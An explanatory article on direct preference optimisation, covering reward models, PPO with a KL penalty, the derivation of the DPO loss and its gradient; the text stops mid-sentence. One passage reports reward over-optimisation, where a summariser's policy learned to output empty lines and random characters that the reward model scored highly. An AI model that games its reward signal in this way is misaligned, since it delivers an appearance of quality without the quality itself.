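# Direct preference optimisation and related methods: learning reward and policy in one contrastive objective

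## Preference pairs, reward models and the two-stage procedure

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate model to the judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. DPO replaces these two stages with one, which trains the language model by minimising a single quantity, the loss function. Many variants followed, known together with DPO as direct alignment methods. DPO had little visible effect for some months. Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it spread among open models in late 2023, after developers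 found that it needed a lower learning rate. Preference training is now one part of a longer sequence that also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check.

DPO starts from the same data, the same model of human choice and the same objective as the two-stage procedure, so those come first.

### Responses and their probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of its token probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

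$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log \pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<j}$ is the sequence of tokens before the $j$-th. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09 and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Long responses have tiny probabilities. For example, a response of 200 tokens at 0.5 each has a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. A response's probability is therefore a poor measure of its quality. Comparing the probabilities that two models give the same response is more useful, and the methods below use the ratio of the two.

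The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) treated the language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. Here, "policy" means the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

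A pretrained model continues text and often does not answer questions. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and training raises the log-probability of those responses. The loss is $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$, averaged over the examples. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 training prompts at this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

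Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the imitation loss does not distinguish between serious errors, such as made-up facts, and trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. The loss also pulls the model towards every demonstration, including the poor ones, and does not mark any response as one to avoid. The fine-tuned model is still useful later as the starting point for the policy. A frozen copy of it also usually serves as the reference model, and the penalty described below discourages the policy from drifting away from it.

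### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked preferred and one dispreferred. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the dispreferred one advises the student to say that he was busy and that professors have to put up with it.

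A mark out of ten would carry more information than a comparison, but when Ziegler and colleagues tried absolute scores in early experiments, people could not make fine distinctions consistently. In synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

Researchers have collected preference data in different ways. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four responses, so that reading a prompt once produced more than one comparison. Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers two summaries of a Reddit post at a time, drawn from the current policy, the initial policy, human-written summaries and several baselines, and released 64,832 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 training prompts, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt.

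Preference labels are noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the disagreement probably isn't due to careless contractors. Any method that learns from such data needs to account for the same two responses getting opposite verdicts.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward-model loss

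The usual account is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the difference between two scores fixes the probability of preferring one response to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. A difference of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$, a difference of 2 gives 0.881, and a difference of 3 gives 0.953. Two labellers who independently judge a pair with a score difference of 1, each choosing the higher-scoring response with probability 0.731, will agree only about 61% of the time.

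Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from an older idea in the theory of choice, in which a person perceives each response's score plus a random disturbance and picks the response with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the result is exactly the logistic formula.

The assumption excludes some patterns of preference. A single score per response puts all responses in one order, but a group's pooled preferences may not follow a single order. Zeng and colleagues give an example of three people who each rank three answers consistently. Two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first, so no assignment of scores can reproduce their pooled preferences.

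A reward model is a network that estimates the score. Developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities and put in its place a small linear layer that outputs one number, read off at the last token of the response. They then fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed preferences as probable as possible. In practice they minimise

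$$\mathcal{L}_{R}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the preference pairs. A pair that the model orders correctly with a margin of 1 costs $-\log 0.731 = 0.31$. A tie costs 0.69, and a pair in the wrong order by 1 costs 1.31.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this invariance. Because the loss does not fix a zero point, Ouyang and colleagues had to choose one, and they shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

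Reward models overfit quickly. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together and treated each as an independent observation, one pass through the data caused overfitting, because the same response appeared in several pairs. They solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in a single update. Even then, a reward model predicts preferences only roughly. In a test that withheld one group of labellers at a time, the reward models predicted the withheld group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers whose data they were trained on. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other, and probably near the best achievable on such data.

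### The second stage: reward with a penalty

With the reward model fixed, the second stage trains the policy to produce responses that score well without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and reference model agree, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model.

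Suppose a response has a score of 2 and the policy has made it 150 times as probable as it was under the reference model. The logarithm of 150 is about 5, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.5 and the net reward about 1.5. A response with a score of only 1.8 has a higher net reward if its probability is unchanged, because it incurs no penalty. Halving every score while keeping $\beta$ fixed doubles the penalty's weight relative to the scores.

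The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it was fitted to. A policy optimised freely for high scores will eventually produce bad responses that score well. This is one route to over-optimisation, in which true quality falls while the measured reward keeps rising. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports a crude example from early runs, in which the policy learned to produce strings of empty lines, random characters and broken-off word endings as the rewards grew and the KL divergence rose sharply. The researchers stabilised training by rescaling the reward model's output to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

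The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, it was part of the task itself, because the labellers judged only style and the experimenters relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Proximal policy optimisation in outline

Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise this objective, because a response is a string of discrete tokens and gradients cannot pass from the score back through the sampling step. Practitioners therefore use reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed using simulated robots and video games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

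In each round of PPO, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores the responses, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty, which InstructGPT applies at each token. Another network, called the critic or value function, predicts from a partial response how much reward is still to come. Subtracting this prediction as a baseline gives the advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse each token turned out than expected. The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

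The last component is clipping, which limits how much PPO gains from changing the policy. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so PPO takes several update steps on the same batch, and without a limit these can change the policy so much that it performs badly. Clipping removes any further gain once a favourable change has moved the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. In the robotics tests of Schulman and colleagues, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with that band and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

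The clip limits how far the policy moves within one round from the policy that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty in the objective applies to total drift from the reference model, which stays fixed throughout.

PPO in this form needs four networks in memory:

| Network | Job in the second stage | Trained at this stage? | Usual starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes | Supervised fine-tuned model |
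| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No | Supervised fine-tuned model |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | No | Fine-tuned model with a new output layer, fitted to preference pairs |
| Critic | Predicts the reward still to come | Yes | Reward model |

The policy, reward model and critic can differ in size. Stiennon and colleagues used the same size for all three, whereas Ouyang and colleagues paired policies of up to 175 billion parameters with reward models of 6 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training the largest reward models could be unstable. Some later reinforcement learning methods omit the critic, which Zeng and colleagues say saves memory, but these methods still have to sample from the policy throughout training.

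Developers put up with the two-stage procedure because of its results. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In the summarisation project, a model trained on human feedback beat the human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size did so in 43%.

### What "contrastive" means

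Lambert defines a contrastive loss as one computed from a comparison between two or more examples rather than from each example independently. The reward-model loss is contrastive because it depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and dispreferred responses, so raising the first score lowers the loss as much as reducing the second by the same amount. Supervised fine-tuning is not contrastive, because each demonstration contributes its own log-probability independently of the others.

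PPO also learns from good and bad examples, but it compares each sampled response with the critic's expectation, so it doesn't need a labelled pair. Direct alignment methods train the policy directly on the pairwise comparison. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) describes the preferred response as giving the policy a direction to move toward and the rejected response as giving it a direction to move away from. DPO keeps the reward-model loss but replaces the score with $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

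That substitution raises two questions. The first is whether one loss can both fit the preferences and find the policy that earns the most reward under the KL penalty, when the two-stage procedure needed a separate network and a reinforcement learning loop. The second is whether training no longer involves a reward, or whether the policy still maximises one that isn't written down separately.

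## Deriving the single loss from the two-stage objective

One loss can replace both stages because the second stage has an exact solution. For any reward function, a short formula gives the policy that maximises reward under the KL penalty. The formula can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues substituted this expression into the reward-model loss, leaving only the policy to fit.

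A small example can illustrate each step. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. B has the highest reward, but the reference model produces A more often.

### Rewriting the objective as one divergence

The KL penalty in the second-stage objective is an average over the policy's responses, as the expected reward is, so both fit inside one average. For a single prompt, the objective to maximise is

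$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation without changing which policy is best. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

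This is almost a KL divergence, but the denominator is not a distribution, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training. It multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, so the products need not add up to 1. In the example they are $0.5e = 1.359$, $0.3e^2 = 2.217$ and $0.2$, which add up to 3.776.

Dividing by the total solves this. The total is the partition function, or normaliser:

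$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It depends on the prompt, the reward, the reference model and $\beta$, but not on the policy. Dividing the reweighted probabilities by it gives a proper distribution, $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the original objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

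The divergence in the new term measures the policy's distance from $\pi^*$, which already takes the reward into account, whereas the penalty measures its distance from the reference model, where training starts.

### Reading off the optimum

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This result, Gibbs' inequality, follows from $\log t \le t-1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t=1$. Setting $t=\pi^*/\pi$ and averaging over the policy's responses gives $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\le 0$. The first term of $J$ does not involve the policy, so $\pi^*$ maximises $J$, and the maximum is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

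| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reweighted | Optimal probability | Log-ratio | Log-ratio + log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 3.776 | 1 | | |

The optimal policy in the table has an average reward of 1.534 and a divergence from the reference model of 0.205, so its net value is 1.329, which is $\log 3.776$. The unchanged reference model has an average reward of 1.1 and no divergence penalty, so its net value is also 1.1. A policy that always answers B gets the full reward of 2 but has a divergence of $\log(1/0.3)=1.204$, so its net value is 0.796, which is lower than the reference model's.

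Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that without the penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the optimal policy keeps some probability on every response that the reference model might give, in amounts that depend on $\beta$. At $\beta=5$ the three optimal probabilities are 0.485, 0.356 and 0.159, close to the reference model's probabilities, whereas at $\beta=0.1$ response B has a probability above 0.9999.

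### Solving for the reward

The formula for the optimum is hard to use in place of reinforcement learning in the two-stage procedure, because it contains the partition function, a sum over every possible response. Zeng and colleagues give the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{1000}$ sequences of 200 tokens. That is too many terms to add up, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation.

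They therefore used the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)-\log Z(x)$$

and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive when a response is more probable under the optimal policy than under the reference model, and negative when it is less probable. The second term is the same for every response to the prompt.

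In the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329. Adding $\log Z = 1.329$ to each recovers the original rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Without $\log Z$, the differences are still exact (B is 1 above A and 2 above C), but the two distributions alone don't determine whether the rewards were 1, 2 and 0 or 11, 12 and 10.

This works only if the ratio includes the reference model. The optimal policy's log-probabilities for B and A differ by only 0.489, because A was more probable under the reference model. Dividing by the reference probabilities corrects for this and restores the true difference of 1.

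### Cancelling the partition function

The Bradley–Terry model needs only differences. Written out in full for two responses with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, it is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

Substituting the expression for the reward puts the same factor, $e^{\beta\log Z(x)}=Z(x)^{\beta}$, into the numerator and into both terms of the denominator. It cancels, and what remains is

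$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

The equation no longer contains the sum that nobody could compute. For B against A, it gives $\sigma(0.671+0.329)=\sigma(1)=0.731$, the same probability that the rewards of 2 and 1 give directly. It needs only four probabilities for each pair, two from each model, and a language model can compute the probability of a given response without generating anything.

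The cancellation also works for rankings. In the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses, a person picks the best response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. In the example, the order B, A, C has probability $0.665\times 0.731=0.486$. Each pick is among responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)^{\beta}$ cancels at every stage. Rafailov and colleagues use this to derive a version of the loss for whole rankings.

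### Putting the trainable policy in place of the optimum

So far the equation describes $\pi^*$, which is unknown because the true reward is unknown. The last step replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and chooses the parameters that make the observed preferences as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

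$$\text{with}\quad r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This is the reward-model loss with the policy's implicit reward, $r_\theta$, in place of the reward model's score. The difference inside $\sigma$ is called the margin. The loss is a differentiable function of the policy's parameters, so gradient descent can minimise it without sampling from the policy during training.

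The replacement needs a justification, since $\pi_\theta$ starts out as a copy of the reference model and is nowhere near optimal for the true reward. But it is always optimal for its own implicit reward. Put $r_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ into the formula for the partition function, and the reference probabilities cancel:

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=1$$

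The optimal policy for $r_\theta$ is then $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is $\pi_\theta$. Every setting of the parameters therefore defines both a reward function and the policy that maximises it under the penalty. Training only has to find the setting whose reward fits the preferences, with no second stage to optimise the policy.

Zeng and colleagues describe the same step as removing a constraint. In their account, a faithful one-loss version of the two-stage procedure would search over reward models and require the policy in the loss to be optimal for the current reward model. DPO searches over policies and drops this requirement. Dropping it changes nothing when the search covers all rewards and all policies, since every policy is optimal for some reward. It can change the result when networks and data are limited, as they are in real training runs, and Zeng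 and colleagues conclude that the two methods are then not equivalent.

In the example, the optimal policy minimises the loss. Suppose a large number of people compare each of the three pairs equally often, and choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. At the start the policy equals the reference model, all margins are zero, and the average loss is $\log 2=0.693$. At the optimal policy the loss is 0.510, and no policy can go lower because people's choices are partly random. A policy that moves too far from the reference model, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.89 and 0.01, has a loss of 0.630. It ranks the responses correctly but predicts near-unanimous choices, so the minority who chose otherwise raise its loss. In this setting the noise in the labels determines how far the policy moves.

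### Rewards that differ by a function of the prompt

The loss recovers reward differences and not levels, which raises the question of whether it has thrown something away. Rafailov and colleagues answer it by sorting reward functions into equivalence classes. Two rewards belong to the same class if their difference depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$$

The function $f$ can add 10 to the reward of every answer to one question and subtract 3 from the reward of every answer to another, but it cannot change the difference in reward between two answers to the same question.

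Two lemmas show that reward functions in the same class produce the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. The first is the invariance already seen in the reward-model loss. The second holds because adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies every reweighted probability and the partition function by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so their ratio does not change. In the example, raising the rewards to 11, 12 and 10 increases $Z$ from 3.776 to about 83,000 and leaves the optimal probabilities at 0.360, 0.587 and 0.053.

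By Theorem 1, every class contains a reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. To prove this, we subtract $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$. The new reward is in the same class because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt, and by the formula for the reward it equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Restricting the search to implicit rewards therefore excludes no pattern of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward could produce.

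Each class contains only one such reward. If the implicit rewards of two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differed by $f(x)$, then $\pi'$ would equal $\pi\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response. Each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be zero. DPO selects the member whose partition function is 1. In the example's class, this member has the values −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329, whichever member one starts from.

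Implicit rewards therefore can't show whether answers to one prompt are better than answers to another. Suppose all three answers to one question are poor and all three answers to another are excellent, but the two sets have the same gaps in quality and the same reference probabilities. The implicit rewards for the two questions will then be identical. An implicit reward of 0.671 means that B is better than the other answers to the same prompt, but doesn't indicate whether B is good. A separate reward model fitted to the same pairs has no better evidence about this because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, pairwise labels determine any reward only up to shifts that depend on the prompt.

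*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from whole responses to partial ones. It assigns a reward to each prefix of a response, and treats two rewards as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt and the tokens before the latest one. Each class of equivalent rewards also contains exactly one that equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the latest token.

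### Premises of the derivation

The algebra is exact, but its conclusion, that minimising the DPO loss yields the policy with the highest penalised reward, depends on four premises:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, or Plackett–Luce for rankings. The substitution uses this.
- The policy can express the optimum. The derivation searches over all probability distributions, while a real network can represent only some of them.
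- The reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Otherwise some of the ratios are undefined.
- There is enough data. The derivation deals with true preference probabilities, and training has a finite set of labelled pairs from which to estimate them.

Later sections test these premises.

### What was new in 2023

The closed-form optimum predates direct preference optimisation. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes its structure as classical in relative-entropy policy search and in work that treats reinforcement learning as statistical inference. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) derived the same exponential formula, including the partition function, for controlling simulated characters. In their version, the starting distribution is the policy that collected the data, and the advantage replaces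 the reward. They used the formula in the forward direction, from known rewards to a policy. They weighted each recorded action by the exponential of its advantage and trained a new policy to imitate the actions in proportion to their weights.

Korbak and colleagues stated the formula for language models a year before DPO and interpreted it as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ serves as the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of B against A are 0.3 to 0.5, or 0.6. The rewards multiply these odds by $e$, which gives posterior odds of 1.63, the ratio of 0.587 to 0.360. Korbak and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for the problem because the goal is to approximate a distribution, not to find the best action. They still took the reward model as given and looked for ways to reach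 the posterior from it.

Economists and psychologists also knew the closed-form optimum. Zeng and colleagues trace it to the theory of choice, where it describes someone who maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a default way of choosing. Both parts of the DPO derivation, the Bradley–Terry model and the closed-form optimum, were therefore standard models of choice. The new step was to solve the closed-form optimum for the reward and substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry model.

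DPO was not the first method to train a policy with a contrastive preference loss. An, Lee and colleagues (2023) did so for robot control in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, which first appeared in January 2023, some months before DPO, although its later version refers to DPO as concurrent. Their data were pairs of short recorded movements, with a human judgement of which was better. They found that reward models fitted to such judgements often failed to match the true reward, and argued that predicting the preference itself is an easier task.

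Their method measures how far the policy is from each recording, as the average distance between the action the policy would take and the action in the recording. If $d_w$ is the distance to the preferred recording and $d_l$ the distance to the dispreferred one, the score to maximise is

$$\log\frac{e^{-d_w}}{e^{-d_w}+e^{-d_l}}=\log\sigma(d_l-d_w)$$

This has the same logistic form as the DPO loss, with a negative distance in place of the implicit reward. The score does not change if both distances grow by the same amount, so a policy could drift away from the good recording without increasing the loss. An and colleagues corrected this by multiplying $d_l$ by a number below 1, which makes the score fall when both distances grow equally.

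The method performed well on control tasks. On six simulated walking and running tasks, it averaged 78.8 on a normalised scale, compared with 67.8 for the best method that first fitted a reward model to the preferences and 85.1 for the best method that had the true rewards. On two tasks in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen, it averaged 75.7, compared with 52.6 for the best method that had the true rewards. In a preliminary test on a language model, its win rate in human evaluation was 0.697, compared with 0.667 for PPO, but this gap is too small to be strong evidence that the method is better.

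The method still had two stages. An and colleagues had only 100 to 500 labelled pairs per task, so they first trained a network to predict preferences and then used its predictions to label pairs from a much larger collection. The more important difference from DPO is that they chose the distance for its simplicity and did not derive it from a reward objective. A high score means that the policy resembles the preferred recordings more than it resembles the others, but it does not establish that the policy maximises any particular reward under a KL penalty.

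The same is true of several losses for language models from about the same time, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes alongside DPO. One, SLiC-HF, raises the log-probability of the preferred response until it exceeds that of the dispreferred one by a set amount, and adds an imitation term to keep the model's text sensible. Its ranking term compares raw log-probabilities without a reference model, so the gaps between them are not reward differences in the sense used in the derivation. RRHF, which the survey also presents as concurrent with DPO, avoids reinforcement learning but still uses a reward model to rank the responses.

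## What an update does and why training is steadier

The losses that appeared alongside DPO also make preferred responses more probable and dispreferred ones less probable. DPO differs in how much weight it gives each pair, as the gradient of its loss shows.

### The gradient

For a single preference pair, let $u$ be the margin, so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$. The derivative of $\log\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma'(u)/\sigma(u)$. Since $\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma)$, this simplifies to $1-\sigma(u)$, which equals $\sigma(-u)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $-\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta u$. The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities add nothing to $\nabla_\theta u$, and the result is

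$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so the first term in the bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred response, as supervised fine-tuning on that response would. The second term lowers the log-probability of the dispreferred response.

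The factor $\sigma(-u)$ is the pair's weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model with the current implicit reward, it is the probability that a labeller would have chosen the rejected response. The weight is 0.88 for a pair that the implicit reward orders wrongly with a margin of −2, 0.50 for a tie, and 0.12 for a pair in the right order with a margin of 2. Every pair starts at 0.50 because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model.

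The value of $\beta$ determines how far the policy has to move before the weight falls. At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 2 requires a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios, so the odds of the preferred response against the dispreferred one must grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Over two responses of 200 tokens each, this is an average change of only 0.05 in the log-probability of each token. At $\beta=0.5$, the same margin requires a difference of 4.

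The weight applies to the whole response, so every token in it gets the same coefficient, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out. If one sentence in ten makes a response worse, the loss cannot single it out, and the other nine get the same downward coefficient. The exception is an opening that both responses share word for word, because its tokens have the same gradient in both terms and the two cancel.

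### How the weight limits an update

The weight lets training settle at a finite margin. In the three-response example, rewards of 2 for B and 1 for A mean that 73.1% of people prefer B. When the margin in B's favour is $u$, their labels push it up with strength $0.731\,\sigma(-u)$, and the minority's labels push it down with strength $0.269\,\sigma(u)$. The two pushes are equal when $\sigma(u)=0.731$, at a margin of 1, which is the true difference in reward. If the margin rises above 1, the minority's labels gain weight and push it back down. Without the weight, the net upward push would be $0.731-0.269=0.462$ at every margin, and the policy would keep changing.

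Many datasets contain only one label for each pair, so no opposing labels counteract the update. As the margin grows, the weight on that pair shrinks but never reaches zero, so the updates become smaller but continue.

The weight is also the only part of the gradient that contains the reference model. Without it, the update does not depend on where the policy started, so nothing acts as a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues tested this version as "unlikelihood", which maximises the log-probability of the preferred response and minimises that of the dispreferred one. On Reddit posts it produced degenerate text, including a summary consisting almost entirely of the word "when". They left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless. They give sample outputs but no scores for those tasks, though the samples show the failure clearly.

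*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) helps explain the failure. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, so it does not shrink as a response becomes rare. A log-probability also has no lower limit, so an unweighted loss can improve indefinitely by making dispreferred responses rarer, whatever happens to the rest of the model's text.

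In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked the weight during DPO training of Llama 3 8B on two sets of human preferences. It stayed fairly high at first, then declined and levelled off. In a run for which they report gradient sizes, the average size before clipping nevertheless rose from about 30 over the first 83 steps to about 90 over the rest, so the bracket must have grown by more than the weight fell. They also found that adjusting $\beta$ during training to hold the weight near a target raised the model's length-corrected win rate on an automatic benchmark from 19.2% to 22.7%. The usual decline in the weight may therefore slow some useful learning.

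The weighting is a drawback when labels are wrong. If the policy already favours the better response and a labeller marked the worse one as preferred, the margin is negative and the pair gets a high weight. According to *CompassDPO* (2026), a few high-influence pairs can disproportionately affect training, since each pair contributes directly to the update for its batch.

### What the merger removes

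DPO does not sample from the policy during training, so its gradient for a batch of pairs is exact, whereas PPO has to estimate its gradient from the responses it samples. DPO still has some noise of the kind found in supervised fine-tuning, because each batch contains only a few of the pairs.

DPO therefore does not need several parts of the second stage. PPO corrects for the difference between the policy that generated a batch and the policy being updated, and it clips that correction. DPO needs neither step because its data come from a fixed collection that does not depend on the policy. It has no critic because there is no future reward to predict from a partial response. It also does not need to normalise rewards, as Ouyang and colleagues did by shifting InstructGPT's scores, because any constant added to the rewards cancels in the margin. Of the four networks that PPO keeps in memory,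 DPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

Learning the reward and policy together also removes one way for the policy to exploit a scorer's mistakes. In the second stage of two-stage training, the policy can drift towards text on which the fixed reward model is unreliable, as the Icelandic summariser did. DPO evaluates its implicit reward only on responses that labellers compared, and that reward changes with the policy at every step. The policy can still develop errors on responses outside the data, because raising and lowering the probabilities of the labelled responses also changes the probabilities of all the others.

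### The variance argument

Rafailov and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for the instability of the second stage. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO rely on the identity

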